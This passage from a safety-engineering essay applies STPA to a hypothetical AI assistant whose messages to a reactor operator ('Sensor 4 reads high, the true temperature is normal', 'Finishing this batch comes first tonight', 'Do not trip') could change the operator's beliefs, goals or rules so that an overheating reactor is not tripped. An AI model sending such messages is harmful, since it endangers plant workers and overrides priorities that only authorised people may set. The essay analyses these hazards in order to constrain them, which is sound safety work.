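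These results concern the line between beliefs and goals, while *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) concerns the line between goals and ways of choosing. The paper is about inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program infers a reward function from someone's behaviour. The reward function gives a score to each action in each situation and represents what the person wants. The paper models a person as a reward function and a "planner", which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all of the person's biases and mistakes.

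For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. A planner that ignores the reward function and always produces the behaviour is enough to prove this. So an operator who leaves a hot reactor running may value the batch and choose well, or value safety and choose badly. The operator might even want nothing and act from habit.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would generate the explanation, and some absurd explanations are very short. One is that the person wanted to do exactly what they did, which needs hardly any information beyond the behaviour itself. A sensible explanation has to specify many particular human biases and how strong each one is. Reversing both parts of a sensible explanation, so that the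 person wants the opposite and is reliably bad at getting it, adds almost nothing to its length. Further observation can't help either, because their proof already assumes an observer who knows what the person would do in every situation.

They conclude that the observer needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. People judge each other's goals with some success, so they must already share such assumptions.

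The proof applies to an observer who assumes nothing about the operator. Someone analysing a reactor can safely assume that the operator doesn't want an explosion, which rules out the absurd explanations. But that assumption doesn't distinguish an operator who cares too much about the batch from one who follows a bad rule about alarms, because both are ordinary.

Researchers who infer preferences from behaviour have also done useful work despite the problem. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey work in economics and computer science and find that both fields face it. They also describe a system that learned drivers' preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%. A route planner can work well without distinguishing drivers who dislike a road from drivers who wrongly think it's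 slow, but an analyst needs that distinction to choose between correcting an operator's beliefs and correcting the operator's priorities.

*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) shows that some kinds of choices can separate goals from beliefs, even false ones. In its example, a person wants a robot to reach treasure quickly and chooses between two short clips of its movements. In one clip, the robot takes a single step to the left edge of a grid. In the other, it takes a longer route towards the treasure. Someone who wrongly believes that the grid wraps round, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right, will prefer the first clip.

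A program that assumes the person knows the grid will wrongly infer that the person likes the left edge. Marklund and Van Roy's method instead scores each clip on two things, the rewards collected during the clip and the person's own estimate of what will follow from the final position. Fitting both parts to many choices attributes the mistake about the grid to the person's estimate rather than to their goal.

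This doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann, because Marklund and Van Roy assume a good deal about how people choose. In particular, they assume that people rank the clips by the futures they imagine following them, which an operator who just counts alarms doesn't do. The method also needs data that no reactor log contains. Somebody would have to show the operator many pairs of recorded plant histories and ask which of each pair is better.

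### Asking, and changing one thing at a time

The analyst can also ask the operator, "If you leave the reactor running, what is the chance of a runaway?" An answer of 0.02 suggests a changed belief, and an answer of 0.10 suggests something else. This is better than asking whether the assistant changed the operator's priorities, because people in the trolley problem experiment were poor judges of how advice had affected them. Armstrong and Mindermann also cite evidence that people's assessments of their own values vary with details as trivial as the order of the questions.

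However, an operator may not act on the belief they state, which is one reason economists have preferred to use bets to measure beliefs. An operator might also report whatever probability makes the decision look reasonable, so the analyst should ask for it both before and after the decision.

The analyst can also state the probability, so that the operator's own beliefs don't affect the answer. The analyst might ask, "Suppose you knew that the chance was exactly 3%. Would you trip? What about 10%, or 30%?" The probability at which the answer changes is the operator's threshold, whatever the operator believes about tonight. Baccelli discusses a theorem by Edi Karni and David Schmeidler that uses the same principle. Mr Smith compares lotteries over outcomes such as "$50 and the operation has succeeded", with all the probabilities stated. From his answers, the theorist can work out how much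 he values money in each state, then divide those values out of his ordinary bets to recover his beliefs.

Baccelli points out that some of these comparisons don't correspond to any choice a person could actually make, and he argues that every complete solution must go beyond choices in some similar way. An operator can also easily answer a hypothetical question with what the training manual says, then do something else on a real night shift.

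A simulator reduces this problem because the operator has to act. Landy describes experiments that vary how common a signal is, or the penalty for each kind of error, in separate blocks of trials. An analyst could do the same with the reactor, changing one thing at a time. In the table below, each operator has accepted one message and interpreted it literally. The simulator displays a verified chance of a runaway, which the operator believes, and sounds either one alarm or two. The second alarm comes from a duplicate sensor and adds no information.

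| Message accepted | Chance stated beforehand | Trips at 0.10, one alarm? | Trips at 0.30, one alarm? | Trips at 0.10, two alarms? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sensor 4 reads high, the true temperature is normal" | 0.02 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "A good shift is one without a trip" | 0.10 | No | Yes | No |
| "Wait for a second alarm before tripping" | 0.10 | No | No | Yes |
| "Do not trip" | 0.10 | No | No | No |

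All four patterns are different. The message "Finishing this batch comes first tonight" would lead an operator to the same answers as the message about a good shift, but the analyst can tell them apart by changing what is at stake. If the simulator reports that the batch has already spoiled, an operator who wants a shift without a trip still has a reason to keep going, while one who cares about the batch does not.

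Real results would be harder to interpret. Landy notes that people set their criterion badly when the event they are looking for is rare, as a runaway should be. Their criterion also drifts during a session, and the effects of changing probabilities and payoffs don't always add up as the theory predicts. To tell a raised threshold from ordinary variation, the analyst would need many trials and a comparison group that hasn't seen the messages.

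### The correction test

The simplest of these checks is the correction test, shown in one column of the table. The analyst gives the operator verified facts about the process and sees whether the unsafe choice persists. When the operator who believed the message about sensor 4 learns that the chance is really 0.10, they expect carrying on to cost 2 and a trip to cost 1, so they trip. The operator to whom a trip feels like 4 already knew the chance and still doesn't trip. Operators who are waiting for a second alarm or obeying an instruction don't trip either. The test can therefore show that something other than a false belief is behind the choice, but the analyst needs the other columns to identify what it is.

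The correction has to cover everything relevant that the operator might be wrong about. An operator who now knows the true temperature may still think that an automatic system is about to trip the reactor. If the operator then doesn't trip it, this would look like a changed goal, when the cause is a second false belief. The correction should also contain only facts. "The reactor is too hot, so trip it" also gives an instruction, and if the operator trips the reactor, the analyst won't know whether the fact or the instruction caused it.

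An operator may also distrust the correction. Suppose the assistant has persuaded the operator that the chance is 0.02, and an engineer then gives the true figure of 0.10. An operator who weights the two figures equally arrives at 0.06 and trips, but one who gives the engineer's figure only a quarter of the weight arrives at 0.04, which is below the threshold, and doesn't. The unsafe choice then persists because of a false belief. To check for this, the analyst can ask the operator for the chance again after the correction. If the answer is 0.04, the operator hasn't fully accepted the correction, and the test can't show whether the operator's goals changed.

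The opposite mistake is harder to catch, because a changed goal can bias how the operator reads the evidence. An operator who badly wants to finish the batch has a motive to doubt the sensor. Suppose a message about the batch raises the loss the operator assigns to a trip to 1.5, which raises the threshold to 0.075. Wishful thinking then lowers the believed chance from 0.10 to 0.04, so the operator doesn't trip. After the correction, the believed chance returns to 0.10, which is above the new threshold, and the operator trips. The test correctly detects a false belief, but the message about the batch produced that belief, and the threshold is still raised. If the chance is later 0.06, this operator will leave the reactor running even with all the facts right.

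The managers at Morton Thiokol may have been in a similar state. After hearing a request to think like managers, they found technical reasons to believe the O-rings would hold. Correcting those reasons might have stopped the launch without changing whatever had made the managers favor them.

A correction can also change the operator's behaviour for reasons unrelated to its content. When an engineer phones the control room with a verified temperature, the operator learns that somebody is watching, and not tripping becomes harder to explain afterwards. To check for this, the analyst could have the engineer phone some operators with verified facts that have no bearing on the decision. If those operators also start tripping, the call itself is causing at least part of the change.

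## Do these messages need a causal category of their own?

Suppose an operator in a simulator test has every fact about the reactor right and still doesn't trip it. The analyst has to write a loss scenario, and STPA already has headings for false beliefs, inadequate decision-making and unsafe inputs from other controllers. An engineer could reasonably object to adding another, since each heading takes time to teach and gives analysts something else to disagree about.

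A separate category for changed goals is worth having if such changes come about differently from the causes STPA already names, if analysts could use some evidence to distinguish them from those causes, and if they need different remedies. Analysts must also be able to apply the category consistently.

STPA's headings sort causes, so the proposed category would be a new kind of cause. "Goal-changing", however, describes a message by the change it would make in an operator who took it literally. The message's actual effects may be different, and there may be several. The cause of an unsafe action is whichever effect explains that action. For example, an operator might read "A good shift is one without a trip", come to dislike trips, and later fail to trip the reactor only because she was looking at the wrong screen. Her changed goal would not have caused the UCA.

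### What STPA claims to cover

Leveson and Thomas call their four types of unsafe control action "provably complete", which means that no message could produce a fifth. The claim is plausible because the types depend only on whether a controller gives an action, when, and for how long, not on the controller's reasons. An operator with the wrong priorities can fail to trip the reactor or trip it too late, and so can an operator with a false belief.

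They claim much less for their guidance on causes, which they call "almost surely incomplete". Thomas's newer procedure first sorts scenarios into four broad classes:

- The controller acts unsafely although an input correctly showed the situation.
- The inputs didn't adequately show the situation.
- The controller's action doesn't reach the process properly, or the process receives an action that the controller never gave.
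- The process misbehaves whatever it receives.

Thomas says this four-class structure can enable mathematical proofs about how much the scenarios cover. An operator who can read the high temperature but doesn't initiate a trip falls into the class where the controller acts unsafely despite a correct input. But his list of common causes within that class ends with "Etc.", so even a proof that the four classes cover everything wouldn't show that the list of causes is complete.

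### Are they changes of belief?

The message "Finishing this batch comes first tonight" seems to describe what management wants. Leveson and Thomas include beliefs about other controllers in the process model, and management is a controller. If management doesn't want this, the operator now has a false belief, which the shift manager can correct with a phone call. Many real cases are probably like this, because people at work often adopt their employer's priorities as soon as they learn them. "A good shift is one without a trip" could likewise be a false claim about how the plant judges its operators.

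However, an operator can know what management wants and not adopt it. One operator may trip the reactor even though she believes that management wants the batch finished. Another may know that management would want a trip but leave the reactor running because she has come to care more about the batch, and the phone call wouldn't help her. An operator can also get into the habit of waiting for a second alarm without any belief about who wants it.

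Somebody could answer that she must at least believe that finishing the batch is good. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), some philosophers think that wanting something is the same as believing it is good. If they are right, every message that changes a goal changes a belief by definition.

The more usual view is that beliefs and desires differ in what PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy, calls "direction of fit". A belief is supposed to fit the world, while a desire leads a person to try to make the world fit it. If the operator believes the reactor is cool and it's hot, the belief is mistaken and ought to change. If the operator wants the batch finished and it isn't, the desire isn't mistaken, and the operator tries to finish the batch.

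David Lewis's *Desire as belief* (1999) describes an apparent exception, in which a philosophy department must choose between your likeable old friend and an unpleasant candidate who is slightly better at philosophy. You vote for the unpleasant one because you believe that would be good, so a belief seems to have moved you against your desires. Lewis replies that you did desire to hire the best candidate, but the desire was "cold", without enthusiasm. An operator could put the batch first in the same dutiful way, and an analyst who looked only for signs of eagerness would miss that desire.

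Lewis also argued that treating desires as beliefs about what is good leads to a contradiction. Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, restate the argument in a few lines. Let A be "the batch finishes" and A° be "it is good that the batch finishes". If desires are beliefs about goodness, then

desire for A = P(A°)

where P is the probability the operator assigns. Lewis adds that learning A is true shouldn't change how much you want it. Together, these two assumptions require P(A° given A) = P(A°), so whether the batch finishes can tell the operator nothing about whether finishing is good.

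But new information can easily break that equality. Suppose the operator starts with even odds on A and on A°, and treats them as independent. Each of the four combinations has a probability of 1/4. Now the operator learns that A and A° aren't both true. Three combinations remain, each with a probability of 1/3, so P(A°) is 1/3. But P(A° given A) is 0, because in the only remaining combination where the batch finishes, finishing isn't good. Learning that the batch will finish would therefore reduce the operator's desire for it from 1/3 to 0, which Lewis's assumption forbids.

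Bradley and List reply that "A and A° aren't both true" is partly a claim about facts and partly a claim about values, so learning it would unsurprisingly change what a person wants. They show that the contradiction disappears if people learn only plain facts and treat questions of fact as independent of questions of value. Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance*, go further and argue that Lewis's assumption is inconsistent with the standard form of the decision theory he used. So Lewis's argument doesn't settle whether goals are beliefs.

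The analyst doesn't need to settle whether goals are beliefs either. In Bradley and List's version, learning a plain fact doesn't change beliefs about what is good. An engineer who phones with the reactor's true temperature would correct the operator's false belief about the temperature, but not the operator's belief that finishing the batch matters most. So even if goals are beliefs, the analyst has to separate beliefs that facts about the reactor can correct from beliefs they can't.

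This depends on treating facts and values as independent, and people often don't. If the assistant writes that the batch comes first because a hospital has run out of the drug, the operator's new priority depends on a claim that somebody can check. If the hospital has plenty, telling the operator so may restore the old priority. The analyst should then record the false belief about the hospital along with the changed goal.

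### Is "control algorithm" wide enough?

The control algorithm is an easier place to put the changed priority. Leveson and Thomas allow for "other factors" in the control algorithm, and these can include both an operator's goals and a rule about alarms. Barrett and colleagues used this heading for overseers who were unwilling to shut down an AI. An engineer who dislikes extra categories could say that no category is missing and that analysts only need to remember that people have priorities.

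The problem is the questions that the heading prompts an analyst to ask. The three flaws that Leveson and Thomas list all concern the "specified" algorithm, but nobody specified how much the operator should care about the batch. The rule that the plant did specify, a trip above the safe limit, is as sound as before.

The closest existing category is that the operator carried out the specified algorithm badly, but this also covers forgetting the procedure, being too tired to follow it and pressing the wrong button. It suggests retraining, even though the operator who received the message can already recite the procedure.

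The heading also combines goals with rules, which affect different decisions. Suppose the operator can instead treat overheating with an emergency coolant that ruins the batch. An operator who has accepted "Wait for a second alarm before tripping" can still use the coolant at the first alarm, because the rule only covers trips. An operator who puts the batch first has a reason to avoid both the trip and the coolant. If the analyst records "inadequate control algorithm" in each case and the plant responds with a firmer rule about tripping, the operator waiting for a second alarm will probably be safe. The operator trying to save the batch may obey the new rule and still delay the coolant at temperatures where only the coolant is needed.

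The best practical reason for recording goals separately is that a changed goal can cause many different unsafe control actions. An analyst who finds a changed goal should therefore recheck the operator's other control actions, including those the message didn't mention. A changed rule usually needs a narrower search, though a broad enough rule ("never do anything that costs product") can affect as many control actions as a goal.

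### Catching the message at its source

If the assistant counts as a controller, it may seem unnecessary to describe the operator's mind. A message about priorities can be a control action, as it is when a manager sends it, so one of the assistant's unsafe control actions (UCAs) would be "assistant tells the operator to put the batch first when the reactor is above its safe limit". Leveson and Thomas have the analyst turn each UCA into a constraint on the controller. Here the constraint would be that the assistant must not send that message when the reactor is above its safe limit.

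Constraining the assistant's messages has three advantages. Engineers have far more control over what an assistant can send than over what an operator cares about. Nobody has to work out whether a message changed a belief or a goal, which can't be determined from the operator's choices alone. The constraint also covers all the reactor messages, whatever effect each one has.

The search for UCAs covers the assistant's messages only if the analyst has drawn them as control actions. Many plants would presumably describe a text assistant as a source of information. Leveson and Thomas say that such mistakes usually matter little. If an analyst labels a control action as feedback, the search for UCAs will miss it, but the analyst will find the same scenario in a later step, when considering what happens if that feedback is missing or late.

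A message such as "Finishing this batch comes first tonight" can arrive on time and still be dangerous, because the operator may accept it. The analyst could ask whether the information was incorrect, but the message makes no claim about the state of the reactor. Thomas's procedure has a similar gap. When a bad choice depends on some other input, the analyst identifies the input and, if necessary, examines its source by asking why the input didn't adequately show the situation. That question doesn't fit a message about priorities, which isn't meant to report conditions such as the reactor's temperature.

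Even an analyst who treats the message as control can easily miss it because of its timing. The assistant might send it at eight in the evening, when the reactor is cool and there is no overheating for the operator to ignore. A rule against sending it *while the reactor is above the limit* would allow it. By midnight the reactor is too hot, and the operator is still following the evening's priority.

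STPA can handle this if the analyst treats the priority as an action that stays in force until somebody withdraws it, like continuous braking. The UCA then becomes "assistant leaves the batch in first place too long after the temperature starts to rise". "A good shift is one without a trip" has no stated end, so the analyst would have to decide when it should have stopped applying.

Recording only the assistant's message also leaves out its effect on the operator. If the plant turns the assistant off, the operator may still wait for second alarms or judge shifts by the number of trips, and may pass these habits on to a trainee. The trainee could then make the same mistake without ever having read the messages. The habits came from an unsafe control input, but they are now a separate problem that fixing the assistant won't solve.

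### Giving goals a separate place

Thomas's model of the controller avoids most of these difficulties because it has a separate part for responsibilities, so the analyst can record both the message and the goal it changed.

Thomas also shows how the compartments can suggest different fixes. He imagines a version of the Mars lander whose engine controller ignores the touchdown sensors for the rest of the descent once it has registered a fault. He asks whether the designers could give the controller a way to recover from the fault (responsibilities), have it disregard faults when it is about to shut down the engines (updating of the process model), or have it accept agreement between two sensors out of three (control algorithm). He also suggests the radar altimeter as a backup input. But the example concerns software, whose designers can see and change every compartment, so it doesn't show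 that the compartments are equally distinct in people.

Analysts may not use the compartments consistently. When Phillips and colleagues applied an earlier set of questions to truck drivers, answers about what a driver knew kept turning into answers about how the driver chose. Thomas lists better consistency and repeatability among the advantages of his procedure, but gives no figures for either. He reports that every application of the procedure uncovered critical scenarios that people had previously overlooked, and he cites 14 examples, mostly from aviation, cars and software. That is encouraging, but two teams could both find more scenarios and still classify them differently. Thomas also acknowledges that the procedure takes longer to teach.

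Researchers could test the separate category with a simple experiment. They would give several analysts the same AI messages to operators and descriptions of what followed, have them classify the causes independently, and count how often they agreed. If the analysts mostly agreed about false beliefs but split evenly over whether a message had changed a goal or a rule, the separate category would be less useful than it looks.

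Disagreement over classification matters less before an accident than after one. An investigator has to decide what happened, but an analyst working on a plant that hasn't been built only has to think of what could happen, and can write one scenario in which the operator's belief changed and another in which the goal did. If two analysts file the same scenario under different headings, the plant's hazard analysis still includes it. At that stage, a heading is useful mainly because it prompts analysts to look for such scenarios. That may not always be enough, since the analysts in the port study had a prompt about goals and still overlooked the drivers' goals at first, though a more prominent heading might have helped.

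Thomas's compartment for responsibilities would also need more detail to be useful with people. He lists ways that updating beliefs can go wrong, including stopping too soon and going on too long, but he gives no such list for responsibilities. The same pattern fits them quite well. An operator might never adopt the plant's priorities, might adopt the wrong ones from a message, might be slow to return to the usual ones, or might still be putting production first a week after a message that applied only to "tonight."

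### Six messages

The table below shows what a separate heading for goals adds, assuming the operator takes each of the five original messages literally. It also includes a sixth message that is harder to classify.

| Message | What changes in the operator | Do verified facts about the reactor lead to a trip? | Remedy for the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sensor 4 reads high, the true temperature is normal" | A belief about the temperature | Yes | A reading the operator trusts |
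| "Finishing this batch comes first tonight" | The ranking of two goals | No | Somebody with authority restores the ranking |
| "A good shift is one without a trip" | What counts as success | No | A different way of judging shifts |
| "Wait for a second alarm before tripping" | The rule for acting on alarms | No | Practice in tripping at the first alarm |
| "Do not trip" | Perhaps nothing beyond this one action | No | A clear rule about who can forbid a trip |
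| "Trips are rarely needed, so do not let one spoil the batch" | Possibly a belief, a goal and a rule | Sometimes | Depends on which of them changed |

If the analyst treated every message as a change to a belief, the remedy would be right for the message about sensor 4 but wrong for most of the others. If "control algorithm" were the only alternative, the messages about the batch, the good shift and the second alarm would share a category, although they need three different remedies. Treating all six messages as unsafe inputs would cover them at the source but would not show which remedy the operator needs. A separate category for goals distinguishes the messages about the batch and the good shift from the one about the second alarm. The rule about alarms can stay under the control algorithm, and "Do not trip" is an unsafe control input that doesn't need a new category.

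The mixed message is probably closer to what an assistant would write. "Trips are rarely needed" may well be true, so a check for false statements would let it pass. But it describes trips in general, and tonight there is an alarm. The word "so" also presents a priority as though it followed from the fact, but how rarely trips are needed doesn't determine how much a spoiled batch matters when a trip is needed.

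The effects can also combine. In the earlier numerical example, the chance of a runaway was 0.10, a runaway caused a loss of 20 and a trip caused a loss of 1. Suppose the mixed message lowers the operator's estimate of that chance to 0.06 and raises the loss the operator assigns to a trip to 1.5.

| What changed | Expected cost of carrying on | Felt cost of a trip | Does the operator trip? |
|---|---|---|---|
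| Nothing | 2.0 | 1.0 | Yes |
| The belief only | 1.2 | 1.0 | Yes |
| The goal only | 2.0 | 1.5 | Yes |
| Both | 1.2 | 1.5 | No |

Neither change alone would have prevented the trip, so an analyst who insists on one cause per message will leave out a necessary cause. The correction test would also mislead an analyst who stopped too early, because an operator told the true chance would trip, but the raised cost of a trip would still be in place.

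The loss scenario for this message therefore has to include the source and both changes in the operator. It might read: "The assistant writes that trips are rarely needed and shouldn't spoil the batch. The operator sees the high temperature but underestimates the chance of a runaway and gives more weight to the lost batch than the plant intends. The operator does not trip the reactor."

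## How would an analyst find such messages before the system is used?

An analyst can list the dangerous things an operator might do with the plant's controls, then work back to the kinds of message that could lead to each. This is possible because an operator has only a few controls, whereas nobody can list every sentence an assistant might send. The scenario for the mixed message was easy to write because the message already existed, but an analyst working on a plant that hasn't opened has no messages to read.

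An analyst would mostly follow STPA's four standard steps. For an assistant that sends only text, the analyst would also need three things that aren't part of the standard method: a record of the goals and rules the plant intends the operator to follow, a control diagram that shows the assistant's messages in two ways, and a check that different analysts classify messages alike.

### A record of intended goals and rules

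In the first step of standard STPA, the analyst identifies a loss (death or injury), a hazard (a reactor temperature above the safe limit) and a constraint (the temperature must stay below the limit). Leveson and Thomas also recommend a fallback constraint in case the hazard happens anyway. Here, the plant would have to detect that the temperature had passed the limit and prevent injury.

So far, the analyst hasn't written down what the operator should care about. Leveson and Thomas come closer to this in the second step, where engineers assign responsibilities to each controller. In their braking example, the flight crew is responsible for deciding when the aircraft needs to brake. Leveson and Thomas advise checking the responsibilities for conflicts, but a list of responsibilities doesn't settle which goal should take priority. In another of their examples, air traffic control has to keep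 aircraft apart and also wants to get as many flights through as possible. A message that changed the balance between those two goals might not contradict any listed responsibility.

The analyst would therefore start by writing down the operator's intended goals, their order, the main decision rules, and who may change each of these. For the reactor, the record might look like this.

| Entry | What the plant intends | Who may change it |
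|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Keep the reactor below its temperature limit | Nobody during a shift |
| Order of priorities | People, then equipment, then the batch | Plant manager, in writing |
| What counts as success | No hazard during the shift, with or without a trip | Plant manager, in writing |
| Decision rule | Trip at the first alarm above the limit | Process safety engineer, after a review |
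| Authority over the trip | The operator may always trip, and nobody may forbid it above the limit | Nobody during a shift |
| Emergency priority | During a fire, avoid optional shutdowns, because the reactor makes steam for the fire pumps | Shift manager, until the fire is out |

The assistant doesn't appear in the last column. It may pass on the shift manager's order during a fire, but any change it makes to these entries by itself is unauthorised, however reasonable the message sounds.

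The record also helps the analyst distinguish dynamic responsibilities from adaptive ones, because it shows who may order a change. The shift manager's fire order creates a dynamic responsibility, while an operator who puts the batch first because the assistant suggested it has adopted an adaptive one.

Operators may already depart from the record, so the analyst should interview them as well as their managers. If operators usually wait for a second alarm because the first is so often false, they will show little resistance to a message that recommends waiting.

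Harrington's master's thesis, *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of Sociotechnical Systems* (2025), which Leveson supervised, makes it easier to record such departures. Harrington uses "responsibilities" only for duties, whereas Thomas's use of the word can also cover wants, and adds a "current goal" to the model of a human controller. In one of the thesis's examples, a clinician who wants to cut costs may choose a different treatment from one who wants to stay on good terms with a drug company, even if both have the same information about the patient. Harrington also notes that different inputs may change which goal a person puts first. The batch message would be such an input, and the analyst could detect its effect by comparing the operator's current goal with the record.

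### Drawing each message twice

The second step is to draw the control diagram. The plant's managers go at the top, the operator below them and the reactor at the bottom. The trip command goes down from the operator to the reactor, and temperature readings and alarms come back up. Most analysts would probably put the assistant beside the operator and draw its messages as a sideways arrow, which stands for information that is neither control nor feedback.

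The analyst adds a downward arrow to the diagram, from the assistant to the operator, for any message that could set a goal, a rule or an action. The same text then appears both as information and as control. Without this arrow, the analyst might never ask when a true message would be dangerous.

In the handbook's convention, height on the diagram indicates authority. The downward arrow from the assistant to the operators follows this convention loosely, because the plant may not have given the assistant any authority. The analyst draws it only to consider what happens if operators treat the assistant's messages as orders.

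Leveson and Thomas suggest starting with broad actions, such as a climb, before listing individual switches and levers. The assistant's control actions can be equally broad:

- It sets a priority.
- It defines success.
- It gives a rule.
- It names an action to take or avoid.

The diagram should also show the feedback the assistant needs. Leveson and Thomas derive a controller's feedback from its responsibilities by asking what the controller must believe to carry them out. Suppose the plant lets the assistant pass on the fire priority and makes it responsible for withdrawing that priority afterwards. The assistant then needs a signal from the fire alarm system to determine whether the fire is still burning. It also needs information about whether the operator is still following the priority, which an ordinary chat window supplies only if the operator mentions it. The analyst can identify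 this missing feedback as a design flaw before considering any dangerous messages.

### When would the assistant's messages be unsafe?

In the third step, the analyst takes each control action and looks for unsafe cases of all four types. This is standard STPA, although the controller is now the assistant and its control actions are messages. For "sets a priority", the unsafe control actions (UCAs) could include these:

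- **Not given:** The assistant doesn't pass on the shift manager's order to return to normal priorities when the reactor is above its safe limit.
- **Given:** The assistant tells the operator that the batch comes first when the reactor is above its safe limit.
- **Wrong time:** The assistant tells the operator that the batch comes first too soon after a restart, before the temperature has settled.
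- **Applied too long:** The assistant leaves the fire priority in force after the fire is out, while the reactor temperature is rising towards its limit.

A reviewer would have been right to approve the fire priority when the assistant sent it, because the pumps needed steam, the reactor was below its limit, and an optional shutdown could have led to deaths. Two hours later the fire is out, but nobody has told the operator to go back to normal. When the reactor begins to overheat, the operator hesitates to trip it, though the day before they would have done so automatically.

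An analyst could also treat the priority as two commands, one that starts it and one that ends it. The UCA would then be that the assistant ends the priority too late. Leveson and Thomas point out that both descriptions cover the same problem.

They also advise checking whether an action with an adjustable amount could be excessive, insufficient or in the wrong direction. In the message "Wait for a second alarm before tripping", the adjustable amount is the number of alarms. The plant's rule is one, so two is excessive. An analyst who noticed this would also think of messages that raise the temperature at which the operator trips or lengthen the time an alarm has to sound.

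Leveson and Thomas require engineers to keep these UCAs even though a real reactor would probably have an automatic system that trips it if the operator doesn't. STPA considers the worst case, in which the automatic system is out of service or doesn't work as intended. Engineers also wouldn't deliberately design an assistant to send dangerous messages just because there was a backup.

The analyst can then invert each UCA to get a constraint. The last UCA on the list becomes "The assistant must withdraw the fire priority as soon as the fire is out."

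### Four classes of scenario

The third step also gives the operator's own UCA, which is that the operator doesn't trip the reactor when its temperature is above the safe limit. In the fourth step, the analyst explains how this could happen. For this UCA, Thomas's four classes of scenario are:

- **Class 1:** An input correctly shows the operator that the reactor is above its limit, and the operator doesn't trip it.
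- **Class 2:** The reactor is above its limit, but the inputs don't adequately show this to the operator.
- **Class 3:** The operator gives the trip command, but the reactor doesn't receive it.
- **Class 4:** The reactor receives the trip command but doesn't shut down.

A text assistant can't cut a wire or jam a valve, so it can contribute to the last two classes only through other people. For example, it might persuade a technician to put off repairing the trip valve.

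The message about sensor 4 belongs to Class 1 if the operator can still see the sensor's reading, because a correct input is then available. It belongs to Class 2 if the operator relies on the assistant's summary and has no separate temperature display.

Class 1 requires only one correct input. Thomas notes that another input may contradict it or may indicate an overriding condition, such as an emergency. Class 1 can therefore include cases where an assistant's messages compete with a correct thermometer reading.

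### Why would an operator see the danger and not trip?

For Class 1, the analyst asks why the controller would make this decision. The quickest way to find out is to ask people who know the system. Thomas reports that experts on one real project came up with several causes in under 15 minutes, including that the controller had also received something that made the unsafe action appear reasonable. At the reactor, the analyst could ask experienced operators why a competent colleague might see a high temperature and leave the reactor running.

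The analyst can search more thoroughly by taking each element of Thomas's controller model in turn and asking what state of that element would explain the decision. Connecting the answers to an assistant's messages is an addition to Thomas's work, which supplies the elements and the question.

*Process model and interpretation.* The operator might believe that the temperature is normal. Thomas says that identifying a belief usually isn't enough, because the analyst can't prevent it without knowing why the controller would hold it. Here, sensor 4 shows a high temperature, the assistant writes that the sensor reads too high and the true temperature is normal, and the operator believes the assistant. One possible reason, from Harrington's templates, is that the controller is responsible for acting on an input but not for questioning it.

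Under Thomas's stopping rule, the Class 1 search ends at the controller's boundary. Once the analyst has found that the assistant's false message would cause the UCA, the reason the message was false belongs to a Class 2 analysis. For instance, the assistant may have used an old calibration report.

*Responsibilities.* Now suppose the operator knows the temperature. The analyst asks what goal would make it sensible for the operator to leave the reactor running. The operator might be trying to finish the batch, get through the shift without a trip, or keep steam flowing to the fire pumps. Each of these goals differs from the responsibility on record, so the analyst asks who could have made the change. If the assistant could have, the scenario connects to one of the UCAs from the third step.

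*Decision-making.* An operator with the right beliefs and goals could still use a bad rule. Thomas's template for describing such rules has blanks for a condition, an action and a purpose. For the reactor, it might read, "If only one alarm has sounded, the operator may hold back the trip to rule out a false alarm." The message "Wait for a second alarm before tripping" could produce this rule, but so could a run of false alarms, and the analyst should record both possible causes.

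A machine's *current state* usually means its mode. Harrington argues that people have only two states, conscious and unconscious, and that neither is useful to model, so the thesis uses the person's current goal instead. That argument seems too quick, since a tired operator may respond differently from a rested one, but Harrington covers fatigue elsewhere as a reason a person can't identify the right action.

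*Inputs.* If none of the other elements has changed, the operator may simply have received the instruction "Do not trip" and obeyed it.

The search can also find messages that nobody had thought of. Harrington's template for shared responsibilities covers cases where a controller knows that a safe action is needed but believes another controller is responsible for it. At the reactor, the operator might see the high temperature and wait for the shift engineer to decide. An assistant could cause this by writing, "The shift engineer is handling trips tonight." If the engineer doesn't know about this arrangement, nobody trips the reactor, even though the assistant hasn't mentioned the temperature, the batch or the alarms, or told the operator to leave the reactor running.

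The new message mainly changes the operator's belief about another controller, so it belongs in the process model. To correct that belief, someone has to tell the operator that the engineer isn't watching.

### From scenarios to constraints

The table below gives the result for the operator's UCA. In every row, the reactor is above its safe limit, a correct reading is available, and the operator doesn't trip the reactor.

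| Message | Element changed | Why the operator doesn't trip | Constraint on the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sensor 4 reads high, the true temperature is normal" | Process model, through interpretation | Trusts the message over the sensor | Must not dismiss a reading without verified evidence |
| "The shift engineer is handling trips tonight" | Process model | Waits for an engineer who isn't watching | Must not state who is responsible for a trip unless that person has confirmed it |
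| "Finishing this batch comes first tonight" | Responsibilities | Gives the batch more weight than the plant intends | Must not change the recorded order of priorities |
| "A good shift is one without a trip" | Responsibilities | Sees the trip as a failure | Must not count a necessary trip against the operator |
| "Keep the reactor running for the fire pumps" | Responsibilities | Still follows the priority after the fire is out | Must withdraw the priority when the fire is out |
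| "Wait for a second alarm before tripping" | Decision-making | Waits for an alarm that comes too late | Must not add conditions to the trip rule |
| "Do not trip" | Inputs | Obeys the instruction | Must not forbid a trip above the limit |

The constraints state what must be true but don't specify how to achieve it. Leveson and Thomas recommend this for safety constraints in general, because naming a particular solution too early can hide better ones.

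The entries under "Element changed" assume that the operator takes each message literally. For mixed messages, the analyst would write a scenario with more than one change. Leveson and Thomas say the most common mistake in this step is to list single causes instead of scenarios, because the analyst may then miss how causes combine. An analyst could easily make this mistake with the message "Trips are rarely needed, so do not let one spoil the batch."

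### Could somebody plant the message?

In the examples so far, the assistant sent dangerous messages because of bad data or poor design. To cover security, Leveson and Thomas have the analyst also ask whether and how an adversary could introduce each flaw in a control algorithm.

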